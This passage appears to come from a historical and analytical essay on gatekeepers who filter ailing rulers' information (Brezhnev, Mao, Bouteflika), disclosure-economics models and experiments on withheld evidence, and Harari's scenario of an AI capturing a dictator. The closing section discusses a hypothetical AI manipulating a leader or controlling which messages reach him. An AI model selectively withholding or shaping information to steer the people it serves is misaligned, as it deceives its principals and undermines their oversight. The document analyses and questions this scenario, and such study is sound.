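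Chernenko succeeded Andropov in February 1984. Time's *Konstantin Ustinovich Chernenko* reports that he was nominated by the premier, Nikolai Tikhonov, another old associate of Brezhnev's. Chernenko's formal rank also counted. In April 1982 CIA analysts had written that, judging by precedent, the next leader would be a senior party secretary with a seat in the Politburo, and Chernenko owed both posts to Brezhnev. Their friendship made him a candidate, and it was more useful to Brezhnev because of the paperwork Chernenko did. Chernenko was already ill when he took office, and he died thirteen months later.

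### Mao's secretary and Mao's nephew

Zhang Yufeng had far more control over Mao than Chernenko had over Brezhnev. In *The Death of Mao*, a chapter of his memoirs, Mao's doctor Li Zhisui describes how she gained it. In 1974 Mao's longtime confidential secretary went into hospital with lung cancer, and Zhang took over handling the documents that Mao received and returned with comments every day. When his eyesight failed, she read them to him. Late that year Wang Dongxing, who commanded Mao's bodyguard, formally appointed her confidential secretary. Li could see Mao freely, but he says everyone else, including senior Politburo members and Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, had to go through Zhang. In June 1976, Li writes, the premier, Hua Guofeng, came to see Mao while Zhang was asleep. The attendants were afraid to wake her, and Hua left after two hours.

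A nerve disease had also made Mao's speech almost unintelligible, and Zhang was one of the few people who could follow it. She therefore had some share of all four of a gatekeeper's powers. She could keep out visitors, hold back a document, misread it aloud, or misreport his answer. (Li plainly disliked her, and he published his memoirs almost twenty years later.)

Mao could still check on his gatekeepers. When the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, visited him in October 1975, the interpreters wrote down what they thought Mao had said and showed it to him before translating it. Mao could also write notes himself. After an operation on one of his cataracts that summer, he could read official documents again with glasses.

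By then Mao no longer attended Politburo meetings. He had last met its members together on 3 May, when he warned Jiang Qing and her radical allies not to form a "gang of four". Zhou Enlai, the premier, told Mao that day that he had not seen him for almost a year, according to *Chairman Mao's Talk with Members of the Politburo who Were in Beijing* (1975). Zhou had sent his regards two days earlier. If even the premier depended on messages, whoever carried them could matter a great deal.

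In the autumn Mao made his nephew, Mao Yuanxin, his liaison with the Politburo. Mao Yuanxin was in his mid-thirties, came from a party post in the north-east, and shared the radicals' views. He told Mao what the Politburo was doing and told the Politburo what Mao wanted. Neither side could easily check his account with the other. Jiang Qing, Mao's wife, had limited access to her husband and used both Mao Yuanxin and Zhang to get messages to him.

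### Deng Xiaoping's second fall

Deng Xiaoping had already lost power once, early in the Cultural Revolution, the campaign against supposed enemies of socialism that Mao launched in 1966. In *A Photo Essay*, Zweig (2016) recalls what he saw of Deng's second fall while he was a foreign student at Peking University. In mid-1975, with Mao's blessing, Deng began reforms to repair the damage of the Cultural Revolution. Mao gave him authority second only to his own over the party, the government and the army. In late October Mao turned on him, and within about five months Deng had lost power again.

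Mao was backing Deng in the months when he could not read and Zhang had the most power to filter his information. He turned against Deng after regaining some of his sight, within weeks of his nephew's arrival. That timing makes it easy to suspect that the nephew caused the change, but if the radicals had needed to keep Mao uninformed, one would expect him to have turned against Deng while he could not read.

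Mao also objected to letters that Deng had passed on to him. In them Liu Bing, a party official at Tsinghua University, criticised the radicals who ran the university. In October Mao told Wang Dongxing and a vice-premier that Liu's criticism was really aimed at Mao himself. Deng still had his own way of getting letters to Mao, but using it harmed him.

In early November Mao Yuanxin told his uncle Mao that Deng seldom mentioned the achievements of the Cultural Revolution. He was trying to persuade Mao, but the claim was true. Mao had him repeat it to Deng's face, with Wang Dongxing and a general in the room, and Deng rejected it. Later that month Mao offered Deng a way out by asking him to take charge of a party resolution that would judge the Cultural Revolution seventy per cent good. Deng declined.

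Mao Yuanxin had one large advantage because he both accused Deng and reported Deng's defence to Mao. But Wang Dongxing had heard the same conversation and had his own access to Mao. Mao also did not need anyone to interpret Deng's refusal for him. Deng was undoing the Cultural Revolution, which Mao had made clear he would not tolerate, and Mao might have dropped him sooner if he had been better informed.

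*The End of the Maoist Era* (2007), by Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun, and *Mao's Last Revolution* (2006), by Roderick MacFarquhar and Michael Schoenhals, both argue that Mao still made the decisions. His choice of premier strongly supports this view. When Zhou died in January 1976, the radicals wanted the job for one of their own, Zhang Chunqiao. Their ally, Mao's nephew, carried Mao's messages, and they had access to his secretary, yet Mao picked Hua Guofeng, who did not belong to their group. Bormann's failure to remove Göring before 1945 is similar evidence about Hitler.

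Filtering probably mattered more in April. Crowds had gathered in Tiananmen Square to mourn Zhou, many of them with poems attacking the radicals, and on 5 April there was a riot. Mao could not go and see for himself, so he depended on reports his nephew brought from the Politburo, where the radicals were blaming Deng, although he had not organised the crowds. On 7 April the Politburo removed Deng from all his posts and made Hua premier. *Talks Concerning "Criticizing Teng Hsiao-ping and Repulsing Right Deviationist Wind"* (an older spelling of Deng's name), a campaign text from that year, attributes both decisions to Mao's recommendation.

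Of Mao's decisions in these months, Deng's dismissal is the one most likely to have been different had Mao known everything. But somebody had to tell Mao the false claim that Deng was behind the riot, so this counts as persuasion, even though isolation made the claim harder to check. Deng had also lost Mao's confidence before then. And Mao let him keep his party membership, which the radicals can hardly have wanted.

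On 6 October 1976, less than a month after Mao died, Hua, Wang Dongxing and the old marshal Ye Jianying had Jiang Qing, her three allies and Mao Yuanxin arrested. In the weeks before the arrests, the two sides had quarrelled over a sentence. Mao had written Hua a note in April telling him to act according to past principles. The radicals' newspapers printed a deathbed instruction to act according to "the principles laid down", implying that Mao had left orders only they knew. Hua, who unlike the radicals had the wording in Mao's handwriting, said that they had got three of the six Chinese characters wrong.

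In *Hua Guofeng's Speech at the Central Work Conference* (March 1977), Hua attacked the Gang of Four but still called on the party to carry out Mao's line. He did not conclude that the radicals had deceived Mao about Deng. He had a personal reason to treat Mao's last decisions as genuine, since one of them had made him premier. Deng returned to office that July.

### Saïd Bouteflika and the president nobody heard

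In Algeria, by contrast, some people doubted whether the ruler was making decisions at all. Bouteflika, president since 1999, spent eighty days in hospital in Paris after a stroke in April 2013. In April 2014 he won a fourth term with 81 per cent of the vote, although Spencer (2015), in *Is Algeria losing its head?*, notes that he had not given a speech since March 2012. He communicated with his government through occasional letters and appeared on television mainly when foreign dignitaries came.

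Most people thought Saïd Bouteflika, the president's younger brother and official adviser, was in charge. The Oasis Center, a research foundation, reports a belief that he signed presidential decrees himself and appointed ministers. If so, this was the most extreme form of order transmission, in which the gatekeeper invents the orders. *Ruling in name only* (2015), by the political-risk consultancy Menas Associates, names several other influential men, including Ahmed Gaid Salah, the army chief of staff, Amar Saâdani, the leader of the ruling party, and the businessman Ali Haddad. No one has produced a visitor log or a file of summaries like those from Stalin's office, so it is unclear how these men divided the work.

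IEMed's *Algeria and its Permanent Political Crisis*, an essay in a 2015 yearbook on the Mediterranean, agrees that other people made the main decisions on the president's behalf, but argues that the regime wanted the press to portray him as a strong ruler who had tamed the army. He and his entourage then took the blame for a corrupt state. Saïd was under orders not to speak to journalists, so he could not deny the rumours about himself. If this is right, Saïd's reputation as a gatekeeper helped the generals, who held some of the power attributed to him.

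Prosecutors later charged Saïd with interfering in the case against Chakib Khelil, a former energy minister and a friend of the president since childhood. An Algiers prosecutor had announced arrest warrants for Khelil in August 2013, and the Maghreb Times describes the president as furious. Within two months the president had a new justice minister, Tayeb Louh, and the courts eventually dropped the case. At his own trial, Saïd said that his brother had asked him to follow the file and not to give orders, and the court acquitted him. Louh received two years in prison.

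If Saïd told the truth, Khelil escaped trial because Bouteflika wanted to protect a friend, and Saïd only helped his brother do it. In that case, a fully informed president would have made the same decision. But Saïd, like Lammers, had good reason to describe himself as a messenger, and the president, who died in September 2021, never testified. Still, protecting an old friend was in character for Bouteflika, while people who knew him thought some of his later decisions were not.

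### The request of the nineteen

On 1 November 2015 nineteen well-known Algerians, none of them his opponents, wrote to Bouteflika asking to see him. They included Zohra Drif and Lakhdar Bouregaa, veterans of the war of independence; Khalida Toumi, who had been in his government for twelve years; and Louisa Hanoune, the leader of the Workers' Party. They reportedly gave the letter to his chief of staff and his private secretary. Fearing that it would not reach him, they then read it out at a press conference in an Algiers hotel. They wanted to ask him about what they called "serious and false decisions", according to Echorouk Online's *19 national personalities want to meet President Bouteflika*.

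The nineteen had worked out a way to test from outside whether gatekeepers had captured the president. They first looked for decisions that did not fit what they knew of him. One was a proposal in the 2016 budget to give up the state's right of first refusal over certain foreign investments, which Drif said the Bouteflika she knew would never approve. Another was the jailing of senior generals, one of whom had been close to him. The New York Times' *Who Runs Algeria?* (2015) reports that Hanoune also accused a group of businessmen and ministers of manipulating the president to pass measures that helped their businesses. Then the group asked to put the matter to the president himself. They published the letter, which made sure that the public would know if he did not answer.

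The nineteen never got their meeting. Prime Minister Abdelmalek Sellal replied for the president on state television on 9 November. AFP's *Bouteflika in full control of running Algeria* (2015) quotes him as saying that Bouteflika was supervising his programme "on a daily basis and step by step". Saâdani was ruder and told them to ask the French president, François Hollande, who had met Bouteflika that June and praised his alertness, about Bouteflika's state of mind. Four of the nineteen reportedly withdrew under pressure.

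Hanoune concluded that Bouteflika had never seen the letter, because he would have telephoned some of the signatories if he had. Menas Associates treat it as clear that the letter never reached him, but that is too strong. He may have read it and been annoyed that old friends had gone to the press, or he may have been too ill to hold a long conversation but still able to approve decisions.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the refusal should count. Suppose an observer initially thought capture was as likely as not, and that the entourage of a captured president would refuse such a meeting 95 per cent of the time, and a president in full control 60 per cent of the time. The refusal should then raise the observer's estimate of capture from 50 per cent to only about 61 per cent, while a meeting would have lowered it to about 11 per cent. On any similar figures, the public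 would have learned much more from a meeting than from the refusal, and the people under suspicion could prevent a meeting.

The first part of the test, looking for decisions out of character, also has weaknesses. The nineteen were former favourites who had lost access while richer men gained it, so they had a grievance. Rulers also change their minds, especially when the price of oil falls as far as it did that year. Oasis Center mentions a rumour that General Mohamed Mediène was behind the group. The jailed generals were his men, and he had headed the intelligence service for 25 years until he lost the job that September.

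On 29 December Bouteflika chaired a meeting on changes to the constitution, perhaps to dispel talk of a "soft coup", as the Middle East Institute suggests. This was better evidence than Sellal's assurance, but it did not show whether Bouteflika knew what others had signed for him, and nobody at the meeting was likely to ask him about the generals. The nineteen had asked to question him, and a public appearance did not give them that chance.

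### The end of Bouteflika's presidency

Bouteflika's entourage lost power when the army stopped accepting documents issued in his name. In February 2019 huge protests began against his plan to seek a fifth term. On 26 March General Gaid Salah called for his removal under the constitution's procedure for an incapacitated president, which nobody had used in the six years since Bouteflika's stroke. Brookings' *Algeria's army calls for the president's removal* (2019) judged that Gaid Salah probably wanted to remove Bouteflika but keep the regime.

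On 1 April Bouteflika's office announced that he would resign by the end of the month. The army rejected the announcement because it had not come from Bouteflika himself, according to AFP's *Algeria army demands start of impeachment against Bouteflika* (2019). General Gaid Salah said that a "gang" around Bouteflika wrote all the statements in his name. A document that appeared to come from the presidency also circulated, announcing that Bouteflika had sacked Gaid Salah. The defence ministry denied it at once, according to *Presidential office memo sparks confusion in Algeria* (Mekki and Fielder, 2019). Bouteflika resigned on 2 April, and this time state television showed him handing over the letter.

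Gaid Salah's accusation is the most direct statement by an insider that Bouteflika's orders were no longer his own. It was also very convenient for the general, who made it when the president's papers began to threaten him. He had supported the fifth term until a few weeks earlier. He had also become deputy defence minister in 2013, after the stroke, so if the president's papers were worthless from then on, his own appointment was doubtful too.

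Saïd could not get rid of Gaid Salah, the army chief. The North Africa Journal reports that Khaled Nezzar, a former defence minister, claimed Saïd had asked his advice during the protests and had considered declaring a state of emergency and firing the army chief. Prosecutors accused Saïd of plotting with Mediène and Hanoune, even though Hanoune had spent 2015 denouncing the president's entourage. The New Arab reports that a court cleared Saïd of conspiracy in January 2021.

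### What a healthy ruler can still do

Stalin was 73 and months from death when he followed up the note about bread in Ryazan, but he could still read a list, remember an entry and send someone to check. Tiberius was 71 when he planned Sejanus's arrest. Both men could act without perfect information, as long as they had the energy to follow up a suspicion and at least one person outside the gatekeeper's control.

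Mao could still question some of what he heard in 1975, when he read documents, wrote notes and made an accuser face the accused. Brezhnev was probably less able to do so, but no gatekeeper could stop ministers who disagreed from reaching him. This may explain why neither case has a clear example of filtering alone changing a decision. The rulers' illnesses gave Zhang Yufeng and Chernenko more power over other people's access, but did not let them choose policy.

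Bouteflika is the most likely of the three to have been captured, though the evidence does not prove it. If the strongest accusations are true, his entourage went beyond capture and issued decrees in his name. A gatekeeper to a healthy ruler has to hide the right facts to get the decision he wants. Someone who can issue decrees for a president who never speaks in public can disregard what the president knows or believes, and only has to make sure that ministers, judges and generals keep treating the decrees as the president's. Saïd Bouteflika could do that for as long as Gaid Salah found it useful to accept his word.

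## When withholding information changes a decision: models and experiments, 1978–2026

The careers of Poskrebyshev, Bormann and Mao's secretary contain no clear case in which a gatekeeper changed a ruler's policy just by withholding a true report. Such cases might be rare because, as economists who study disclosure have found, anyone who knows that evidence exists can draw conclusions from not seeing it. They have also worked out when this protection fails, and laboratory experiments suggest that many people fail to draw such conclusions.

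### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can see that it holds at most 100. The seller knows the exact number and may say as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. Suppose he says there are at least six. If there were seven, he would have said "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes there are exactly six. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty.

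In what economists call unravelling, a seller with a full box of 100 apples says so. Buyers then know that any seller who keeps quiet has fewer than 100, so a seller with 99 speaks up too, then one with 98, and so on.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who earns a commission and has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of the data but can't falsify it. Milgrom shows that the salesman always ends up revealing everything that matters, except in one outcome where the buyer ignores whatever he hears and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Milgrom sets that outcome aside because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise evidence.

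The proof starts from the fact that the salesman can always show all his data. He will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product, so the buyer's opinion is never lower than the data justify. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average. His opinion therefore can't be too high either, because there would be no low opinions to balance the high ones.

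A chief of staff who wants a war to continue is in much the same position as the salesman. If the ruler knows that the army has sent a report on its losses but doesn't receive it, he can conclude that the losses are heavy, so the chief of staff gains nothing by withholding it.

This protects the ruler only under strict conditions. He has to know that the report exists. Milgrom acknowledges that this is a demanding requirement, since his buyer can in effect check even the claim "I have reported everything I know." The ruler also has to know what the gatekeeper wants, because a missing report is bad news only if the gatekeeper would gladly have shown him a good one. Tiberius trusted Sejanus, so for years he had no reason to ask what the omissions implied.

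Finally, the evidence must be easy to pass on and check. Grossman mentions a doctor who would like to prove to a patient how much he has contributed to the study of ulcers, but who might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. He can easily claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient can't check that. A ruler who reads a one-line summary of a general's forty-page appraisal has the same difficulty.

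### When nobody knows whether there is a report

Milgrom suggested studying a salesman whose buyer doesn't know how many pieces of data the salesman has, but he did not pursue the idea. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied a closely related problem: why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but would not help competitors. One of his explanations is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast, so a manager who says nothing may be hiding bad news or may have no news.

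*Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes the standard version of the model, in which the owner of an asset may or may not receive a private estimate of its value. An owner who receives one discloses it to buyers if it is above a certain threshold and hides it if it is below.

An example with invented numbers shows where the threshold comes from. A ruler is considering a venture worth anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. There is an even chance that his gatekeeper has received a report stating its exact worth, and the gatekeeper wants him to value the venture as highly as possible. If the ruler hears nothing, either there is no report and the venture is worth 50 on average, or the gatekeeper is hiding one and it is worth less. The gatekeeper hides any report of a value below the ruler's estimate after silence, so the threshold equals that estimate, which is about 41.

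Half the time there is no report, and the average in those cases is 50. Another 21 per cent of the time there is a report of less than 41, and these reports average about 21. The average over all the silent cases is therefore (0.50 × 50 + 0.21 × 21) ÷ 0.71, or about 41, so a report of 30 is withheld.

As the ruler grows more certain that a report exists, hiding it becomes harder. If he puts the chance at 90 per cent, the threshold falls to 24, and if he is certain, it falls to zero, as Grossman and Milgrom found. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds the same tendency in a model of investors bidding for a firm, where the threshold drops steadily as an investor becomes more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

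If the ruler goes ahead with any venture he thinks is worth at least 40, he will go ahead every time, because he estimates a venture's worth at 41 even when the gatekeeper reports nothing. In one case in five, the gatekeeper is withholding a report of less than 40 that would have made the ruler call the venture off. If this happens regularly, the ruler is captured, though nobody has lied to him or argued with him. He has not reasoned badly either, since his estimate after silence is correct on average. He is wrong only in the cases that matter to the gatekeeper.

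Hiding reports works only if the ruler is willing to go ahead without news. A ruler who insists on a worth of at least 60 will refuse when he hears nothing, and the gatekeeper can win his consent only by showing him a report that justifies it. In this model, hiding reports can keep a ruler on a course he already favours but can't push him into one he would otherwise refuse. That may be part of why gatekeepers are so hard to distinguish from servants who merely do what the ruler wants.

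Other models make the gatekeeper's omissions less predictable. *Damages and Materiality* describes work by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) in which a manager loses reputation if people learn that he hid something. He hides moderately bad news but reports disasters, because below a second, lower threshold silence harms him more than it helps. A courtier might likewise conceal a shortage of boots but not the loss of an army. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) discusses a two-period model by Beyer and Dye in which managers may disclose faithfully early on to build a reputation for candour. If courtiers do this too, a few unwelcome letters in Stalin's folder don't prove that the rest of the selection was fair.

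A gatekeeper may also want the ruler to reach a particular conclusion rather than the rosiest one. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models an auditor who reveals some findings to a manager so that he can draw conclusions from her silence about the rest. In one example, she reveals every value above about 2.6. When the manager hears nothing, he knows the value is lower and reports about 1.6, which is closer to the figure she wants.

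### Ten reports from the front

The effect of a filter depends heavily on what the ruler knows about it. Suppose victory and defeat are equally likely at the start. Ten commanders form their views independently, and each sends the ruler a report through his gatekeeper. A report is favourable with probability 0.7 if victory is coming and 0.3 if it is not. Three of the ten reports are favourable, and the gatekeeper passes on only those three.

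A favourable report is 7/3 times as likely before a victory as before a defeat, so it multiplies the odds of victory by 7/3. An unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from odds of 1, a ruler who reads all ten reports reaches odds of (7/3)³ × (3/7)⁷, which simplifies to (3/7)⁴, or about 0.034. The probability of victory is therefore 0.034 ÷ 1.034, or about 0.03.

If he sees only the three favourable reports, all of them entirely true, and assumes there are no others, the odds of victory are (7/3)³, or about 12.7, and the probability is 12.7 ÷ 13.7, or about 0.93.

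If a ruler knows that ten commanders wrote and that the gatekeeper burns bad reports, he can work out that the seven missing reports were unfavourable. His estimate then returns to 0.03, so burning the reports has not misled him.

In the case that resembles Dye's model, the ruler knows about the burning but not how many commanders wrote, and he thinks three and ten equally likely. If victory is coming, the chance that exactly three favourable reports reach him is 0.7³ = 0.343 if three wrote. If ten wrote, it is 120 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁷, or about 0.009, because there are 120 ways to pick the three. The average is 0.176. If defeat is coming, the chances are 0.3³ = 0.027 and 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.267, with an average of 0.147. Given three such reports, the probability of victory is therefore 0.176 ÷ (0.176 + 0.147), or about 0.55. If he fights on whenever victory is more likely than defeat,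 he will do so here, even though he has correctly accounted for the burning.

His final estimate depends heavily on how suspicious he is. It would have been 0.86 if he had put the chance that ten wrote at 10 per cent, and 0.15 if he had put it at 90 per cent.

Knowing how many reports were written is not enough if the ruler will read only a few. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations, and showed that the salesman can be expected to report the best ones. Suppose that the ruler will read only three reports, knows that ten commanders wrote, and knows that the gatekeeper picks the three most favourable. If all three are favourable, he can't conclude that the other seven were bad, since there was no room for them. He learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable, which has a probability of 0.998 before a victory and 0.617 before a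 defeat. His estimate of the probability of victory is 0.998 ÷ (0.998 + 0.617), or about 0.62.

| What the ruler sees and assumes | Probability of victory |
|---|---|
| All ten reports | 0.03 |
| Three favourable reports, which he takes for all there are | 0.93 |
| The same three, knowing that ten commanders wrote and that bad reports are missing | 0.03 |
| The same three, thinking it equally likely that three or ten wrote, and knowing the filter | 0.55 |
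| The best three of ten, under a limit of three | 0.62 |

One of the burnt reports might also reach the ruler by another channel, such as a copy that the commander gave to his cousin at court. The naive ruler counts it as one more report. His odds fall from (7/3)³ to (7/3)², or about 5.4, and his probability of victory falls from 0.93 to 0.84. He would need three such reports to return to even odds. The ruler who was unsure whether three or ten had written lowers his estimate much more. If he recognises the report as one that his gatekeeper should have given him, he knows that more than three wrote, so it must have been ten, and his probability falls from 0.55 to 0.03. If it might be an independent opinion that was never sent through the gatekeeper, his probability falls only to 0.34.

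A parallel channel is therefore most useful when it reveals that the gatekeeper is withholding information. A list of everything received, like the one Stalin's staff still compiled for his mail in 1931, could do this without containing any bad news.

The example makes the filter look stronger than it would usually be, because it treats the reports as independent. If the three favourable commanders had all copied the same dispatch, their reports would count as one, and even the naive ruler would only reach 0.70.

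### Do people notice what is missing?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested unravelling directly with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it. The other, the receiver, had to act on what he was or was not told. In theory, senders should have ended up disclosing nearly everything, but they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to judge silence more favourably, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

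Receivers' credulity and senders' silence therefore reinforce each other. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of company earnings forecasts, models this for stock markets. When share prices underreact to silence, investors are treating it as better news than it is, so managers feel less pressure to speak and fewer do.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, looked more closely at the receiver and replaced the sender with a computer. Subjects at a University of Bonn laboratory estimated the average of six numbers, drawn by the computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each subject first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added others only if it needed them to make up three. Subjects knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before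 starting. Correcting for it was easy, because after a high guess any missing number was one of the three low ones and so was worth 70 on average.

In one task the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90, with an average of 110. Subjects who guessed high saw only the first four, which average 130. Filling in 70 for each of the two missing numbers gave the correct average of 110. The median estimate among the 74 subjects in this condition was 120. A control group of 38 had the same information but saw all of it on the screen, with a 70 in place of each missing number, and their median was 110.

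Enke put all eight tasks on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the missing numbers and 1 means ignoring them. The filtered group scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. These are averages, and the typical subject did not make half the correction. About half the subjects answered consistently enough for Enke to identify their method, and 87 per cent of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely. Such differences may average out in a market, but a dictatorship has only one ruler, who may correct fully for missing information or ignore it.

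Most subjects who answered wrongly could have done the arithmetic. Nearly 80 per cent of the subjects Enke asked knew the average of the high numbers and of the low ones. In another version of the experiment, the computer chose the visible numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct. Many subjects still averaged only what they saw. Enke concludes that subjects often did not think of the missing numbers at all.

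A hint to consider the missing numbers cut the median score for ignoring them from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. Harder sums made subjects ignore them more. In one comparison, every missing number was a 70, so the correction was equally easy for everyone, but some subjects saw numbers like 104, 114 and 148 while others saw only 130s. Subjects with the awkward numbers spent longer on each task but still ignored the missing ones more. A ruler given a thick folder of complicated papers may well think less about what it leaves out, and so could someone reading a dense AI summary.

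Enke gave one group six practice tasks and told them the true answer each time, but they went on to ignore the missing numbers as much as everyone else. This is slightly at odds with Jin and colleagues, who limit their finding to people without repeated feedback, though six tasks may be too few to learn from.

The main result has held up. When Enke ran the filtered condition again with 75 new subjects, the mean and median scores were both 0.50. He had found the same pattern in earlier experiments, reported in a 2017 version of the paper, in which the true answer depended on fifteen numbers rather than six. There he let subjects see the estimates of two other people who had received the same filtered information, and hardly anyone revised their own. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of the same error in an investment game in which people learned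 from the outcomes of others. The error did more damage when the other investors were more sophisticated.

Economists still disagree about how fully people neglect information that is withheld from them. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) assumes in its model that readers average whatever they see, but acknowledges that recent work suggests readers are sceptical, though not enough. In the example of the ten reports, this difference could change the decision about war. Someone who ignores the seven missing reports puts the probability at 0.93, while someone who partly corrects for them could end up above or below one half.

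### Leaving out an option

A gatekeeper can also change what a ruler chooses without hiding any facts about the war, by controlling which plans reach him. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants the largest possible budget and can put one proposal to the voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level. The voters will accept any proposal they prefer to the fallback, even if it is far from what they most want.

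An adviser who shows a ruler only one plan can get more of what he wants when rejecting it would leave the ruler worse off. Suppose a ruler wants 50 divisions on the eastern front, dislikes having too many as much as having too few, and currently has 20 there. His chief of staff, who wants as many as possible, brings him a single plan that would raise the number to 79. The ruler signs, because the plan would leave him 29 divisions above his preferred number, while rejecting it would leave him 30 below. If there had already been 40 divisions at the front, he would have refused any plan for more than 60.

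The order of votes can also determine which option a committee picks, as Charles Plott and Michael Levine showed in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They had already used the idea to steer a flying club's choice of aircraft. Suppose three ministers vote on two of three plans, and then on the winner against the third. The first minister ranks the plans A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If they start with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A, so whoever sets the order decides which plan is chosen.

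Control of the options gives a gatekeeper less power over a dictator than over a cabinet. A dictator with a settled ranking of the plans will pick the same one in whatever order he sees them, as long as he sees them all, so a gatekeeper who wants a different choice has to leave out the dictator's favourite. Unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a ruler can also send a proposal back and ask for a different one. Hitler bypassed the draft law that Lammers offered him on killing psychiatric patients. Control of the options works best on a ruler who is too busy or too ignorant of the details to think of an alternative, or who needs the gatekeeper's staff to turn one into a workable plan.

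Omitting a plan that somebody has already drafted is a form of filtering, and a ruler who knows that the draft exists can ask where it is. If the gatekeeper instead makes sure that nobody drafts it, there is no document to hide, and a ruler who read every paper in the building would still find only the plan for 79 divisions.

### Suspicious rulers and laboratory subjects

Dictators differ from the subjects in Bonn in ways that should protect them. They have usually risen by outwitting rivals, and many assume that somebody is deceiving them. Enke's hint reminded subjects about the missing numbers, but Stalin, who liked to check his diplomats' reports against his own informants, hardly needed reminding that people left things out. A ruler can also demand the original document, question its author, and have a dishonest secretary shot. The subjects had a few euros at stake and spent an average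 of 48 seconds on each answer.

The subjects' task was easier in other respects. They knew how many numbers there were, what the computer was hiding and why, and they had nothing else to think about. A ruler seldom knows how many reports there are, what his gatekeeper is hiding or why, and he has hundreds of other papers to read. He may also want to believe the good news, while the subjects in Bonn didn't care whether the average was above 100. He rarely learns the true answer in time to correct himself, and if a war goes badly he can blame traitors rather than his own reading of the reports.

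Suspicion of people also doesn't necessarily make a ruler careful about evidence. Tiberius was guarded with nearly everyone, but not with the man who carried his letters. A ruler who fears plots may look hard at who wrote a report without wondering how many other reports he hasn't seen.

Fear also undermines unravelling. Grossman's seller admits to having six apples because the buyer would otherwise assume he had none. A commander with bad news is better off sending no report if the ruler shoots those who bring it. The gatekeeper may then never have a bad report to burn, and the ruler can end up with three favourable reports without anyone filtering them on purpose.

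Too much suspicion also causes errors. If only three commanders wrote, and all three reports were favourable, the correct probability of victory is 0.93. A ruler who is sure that his gatekeeper has burnt seven other reports will put it at 0.03 and may surrender in a war he is winning. His commanders would find it hard to correct him, because any correction would also have to pass through the gatekeeper's office.

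## AI systems between leaders and their information, 2023–2026

Rulers could dismiss or kill human gatekeepers such as Sejanus, Bormann and Zhang Yufeng. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the next gatekeeper to take control of a dictator could be an AI. In his book *Nexus* (2024) and in interviews about it, he notes that autocrats rarely lose power to democratic revolutions. Their own generals, relatives and ministers are far more likely to overthrow or manipulate them. A dictator who relies on AI therefore takes on a new subordinate, perhaps a more capable one than he has ever had to control.

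Harari thinks an AI would find it harder to take over a democracy than a dictatorship. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, the state governors and the press. To take over a dictatorship, it "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual", he says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. He told Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that an AI could easily do this to Vladimir Putin or to Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Elsewhere, Harari says the only thing missing is for leaders to trust the algorithm enough.

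His historical example is Tiberius. He also imagines a Great Leader in 2050 whose surveillance algorithm wakes him at four in the morning with a warning that the defence minister is about to assassinate him. The leader may die if he doubts the algorithm, but if he believes it and has the minister killed, he becomes its puppet.

The algorithm in this story tries to persuade the leader, who questions its claim. Sejanus, in Tacitus's account, wanted to control access to the emperor instead. Harari quotes Tacitus on this and writes that whoever controls access to an autocrat can control him, but he then turns to manipulation as if the two were the same. An AI that sorts a leader's mail can affect which messages he sees without telling him anything he might doubt.

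### Is a paranoid ruler easy to manipulate?

Harari's comparison with candy is hard to reconcile with the record of human manipulators. Bormann saw Hitler every day for years but could not turn him against Göring until the last week of Hitler's life. Mao listened to his nephew and his secretary, yet chose a premier from outside their group. Even Tiberius was less of a puppet than Harari suggests, since he kept other companions on Capri and destroyed Sejanus with a letter. An AI may be much better at persuasion than any of these people, but the history of courtiers doesn't show that.

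Harari's two conditions are also in tension. The ruler must be paranoid yet trust the algorithm, but a paranoid ruler has plenty of reasons to distrust a machine that other people built and can alter. The combination is possible, since Tiberius suspected nearly everyone except Sejanus, but it is probably less common than Harari implies.

Electe's company newsletter *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* raises a different objection, that calling AI an agent absolves the people who make the decisions. This is too quick as a general claim about AI, since a system can pursue aims that nobody gave it. But the warning is fair when AI works for a ruler. An AI that sorts a president's mail has an administrator who writes its instructions, and for now that administrator is more likely than the software to exploit the position as Sejanus did under Tiberius.

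The contrast with democracies also depends on the decision, because an elected leader is open to capture whenever he decides alone and quickly. Congress can block a law that a misinformed president wants, but it has much less chance of stopping a military strike that he orders within the hour based on a briefing.

Harari wrote in 2024 that no existing AI could manipulate a regime on this scale. Someone would first have to place an AI between a leader and his information, and several governments have begun to do this.

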